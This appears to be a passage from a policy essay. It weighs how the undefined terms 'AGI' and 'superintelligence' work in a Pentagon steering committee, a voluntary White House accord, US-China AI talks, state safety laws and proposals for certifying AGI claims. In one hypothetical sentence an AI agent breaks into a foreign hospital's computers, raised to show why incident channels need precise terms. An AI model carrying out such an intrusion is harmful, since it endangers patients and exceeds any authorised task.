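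The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites a 1980s programme as a warning. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The programme had set goals for itself, and the institute considers it a failure even by those goals. Because AGI has no agreed definition, officials could keep funding a project to acquire it for decades, and critics would struggle to prove that the project had failed.

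### Planning for something undefined

Congress used the term in a binding law, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which was enacted in December 2025. The act required the Secretary of Defense to establish an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" of senior officials by 1 April 2026. The committee's name in an earlier Senate bill was the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", according to Congress Docket's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial*.

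The committee's name no longer mentions AGI, but its duties still do. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) reproduces the provision, which requires the committee to develop a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI. The provision defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI.

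The lack of an agreed definition does little harm here, because the committee's duties begin and end on fixed dates. It must meet at least once every three months, report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and dissolve at the end of that year. An admiral who thinks Astra is AGI and a general who thinks AGI is decades away have the same deadline. They may disagree about what to put in the report, but that is a normal part of planning.

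### Superintelligence at the White House and in talks with China

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

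The accord's signatories are easy to identify, and they can set up a board committee or hire an auditor without deciding whether they have built superintelligence. The term makes the accord's title sound grand, but a company's reported commitments would make just as much sense for the models it already sells. The larger uncertainty is what happens to a company that ignores its commitments, and a precise definition of superintelligence wouldn't help resolve that.

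Four days earlier, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Reuters reported that, according to the American account, both sides had agreed to this term. Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of the term, but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement.

The different names needn't stop the talks. Like the amateurs and biologists at Grinnell's museum, the two governments can work together while describing the work differently. But they will need more precise terms for practical agreements. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials would need to know whether the incident warranted a call and how soon to make it, but not whether the agent was superintelligent.

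### Does talk of AGI delay regulation?

The AI Now Institute thinks a vague goal can do a lot of political damage. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. For example, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that people won't organise themselves to solve climate change anyway, but AGI might solve it. The institute also argues that the race to AGI gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing AI harms people.

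*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that promises of AGI helped motivate a bill, passed by the US House of Representatives in 2025, that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. This is plausible, since someone who expects AGI to bring abundance would worry about slowing it down. But the paper doesn't show that lawmakers voted for the bill because of AGI. Competition with China or a dislike of 50 different sets of rules could also explain the votes.

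The moratorium did not become law, and the three state laws are evidence against the strongest version of the institute's argument, because governments did act. But those laws mostly concern rare catastrophes. An algorithm that unfairly denies thousands of people a loan or a job would not meet the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. So the institute may still be right that fear of powerful future systems draws attention away from present harms. It is less clear that the word "AGI" is to blame, because the legislators worried about those systems without using it.

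Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, by contrast defends the Pentagon committee, arguing that preparing for future risks requires planning now. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) add that the Pentagon's programmes compete fiercely for their leaders' attention, so a duty to report to Congress could prompt officials to do planning they might otherwise neglect. On this view, Congress was right not to wait for researchers to agree on a test.

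I would want to see more results before crediting the word with this.

The law gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and by 30 June 2026 Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed. They warn that busy senior members may hand the work to subordinates, who could settle for a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the hard questions.

Still, a vague term is much less risky in a requirement to plan than in a rule about rights or money. If the Pentagon plans for AGI and it doesn't arrive, officials have wasted some time. But if a regulator wrongly decides that a model is AGI, a company could lose its business, and if the regulator wrongly decides that it isn't, the public could lose its protection. Schmidt's use of the term is riskier, because he asks people to make definite sacrifices now for a benefit that nobody can check.

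### Who should certify a claim of AGI?

No public body currently has the job of certifying AGI. The companies know the most about their own models, but they also have the most to gain from the decision about whether a model qualifies. Aguilera Briones compares a company's definition of AGI to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which people would rightly distrust even if it were technically sound.

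Rules for other categories of AI suggest some alternatives. According to The Next Web, under an American executive order from June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give government agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. Secret tests are harder to train for, and keeping them secret avoids publishing instructions for dangerous attacks. But outsiders can't check the result, which would be a serious weakness in a ruling that affected the whole public.

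The European Commission is more open about its criteria. Since August 2026 it has also been able to evaluate models itself when a company's documents are inadequate or the Commission's scientific panel raises an alarm. Illinois relies on private auditors hired by the companies, though the law has rules about the auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. These auditors will check whether a company complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework. This is a narrower job than judging how intelligent a model is, and auditors are more likely to do it well.

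Aguilera Briones argues that public institutions need "definitional sovereignty", the ability to contest, certify and revise technological categories imported from elsewhere. Suppose a country without a leading AI company copied the Charter's definition into its employment law and required firms to pay for retraining once AGI arrived. Its officials would have to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant in their own economy, where farming might matter more than software. If they accepted OpenAI's announcement that AGI had arrived, a foreign company would in effect decide when their law applied.

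Giving one body the power to certify AGI for every purpose would be a mistake, because an employment ministry needs to know whether a system can do people's jobs, while a security agency needs to know whether it can hack into a power station. For each law, a legislature could choose the ability to test and the threshold, an agency with no stake in the result could run the tests, and courts could hear appeals. The main objection is that a list of specific abilities might miss a system that is dangerous because it combines many moderate ones. The Commission's power to add models below its threshold partly addresses this without requiring anyone to decide what AGI is.

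### What Brockman's and Huang's claims change in law

When Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived, his claim had almost no direct legal effect. The EU's rules for Astra depend on its abilities, its computing power and the Commission's decisions, not on what OpenAI's president calls it. Such a claim no longer affects Microsoft's payments, and it doesn't change the Pentagon committee's deadlines. The American review before Astra's release was voluntary, so the release didn't need the government's approval.

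California forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Brockman's "we're there" is not obviously about such a risk. The law also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and Brockman presented his as a personal opinion. His statement might have a bearing on the reported condition on Amazon's investment, but a remark to journalists seems unlikely to satisfy that condition.

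Huang's post changed even less, because he was talking about another company's model. He runs a publicly traded company, so investors might sue if they thought he had misled them. But they would have to prove that AGI had not arrived, which is hard when the speaker hasn't defined it.

OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity attracted fewer grand headlines, but it could matter more in court. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and from January 2027 New York can fine large developers up to $1 million for a first failure to follow theirs and up to $3 million for later ones. If OpenAI's framework promises certain safeguards for a model at the critical level, leaving them out could break the law. OpenAI still writes the framework itself, and The Next Web reports that the company has been revising it since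 a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But both states require a large developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
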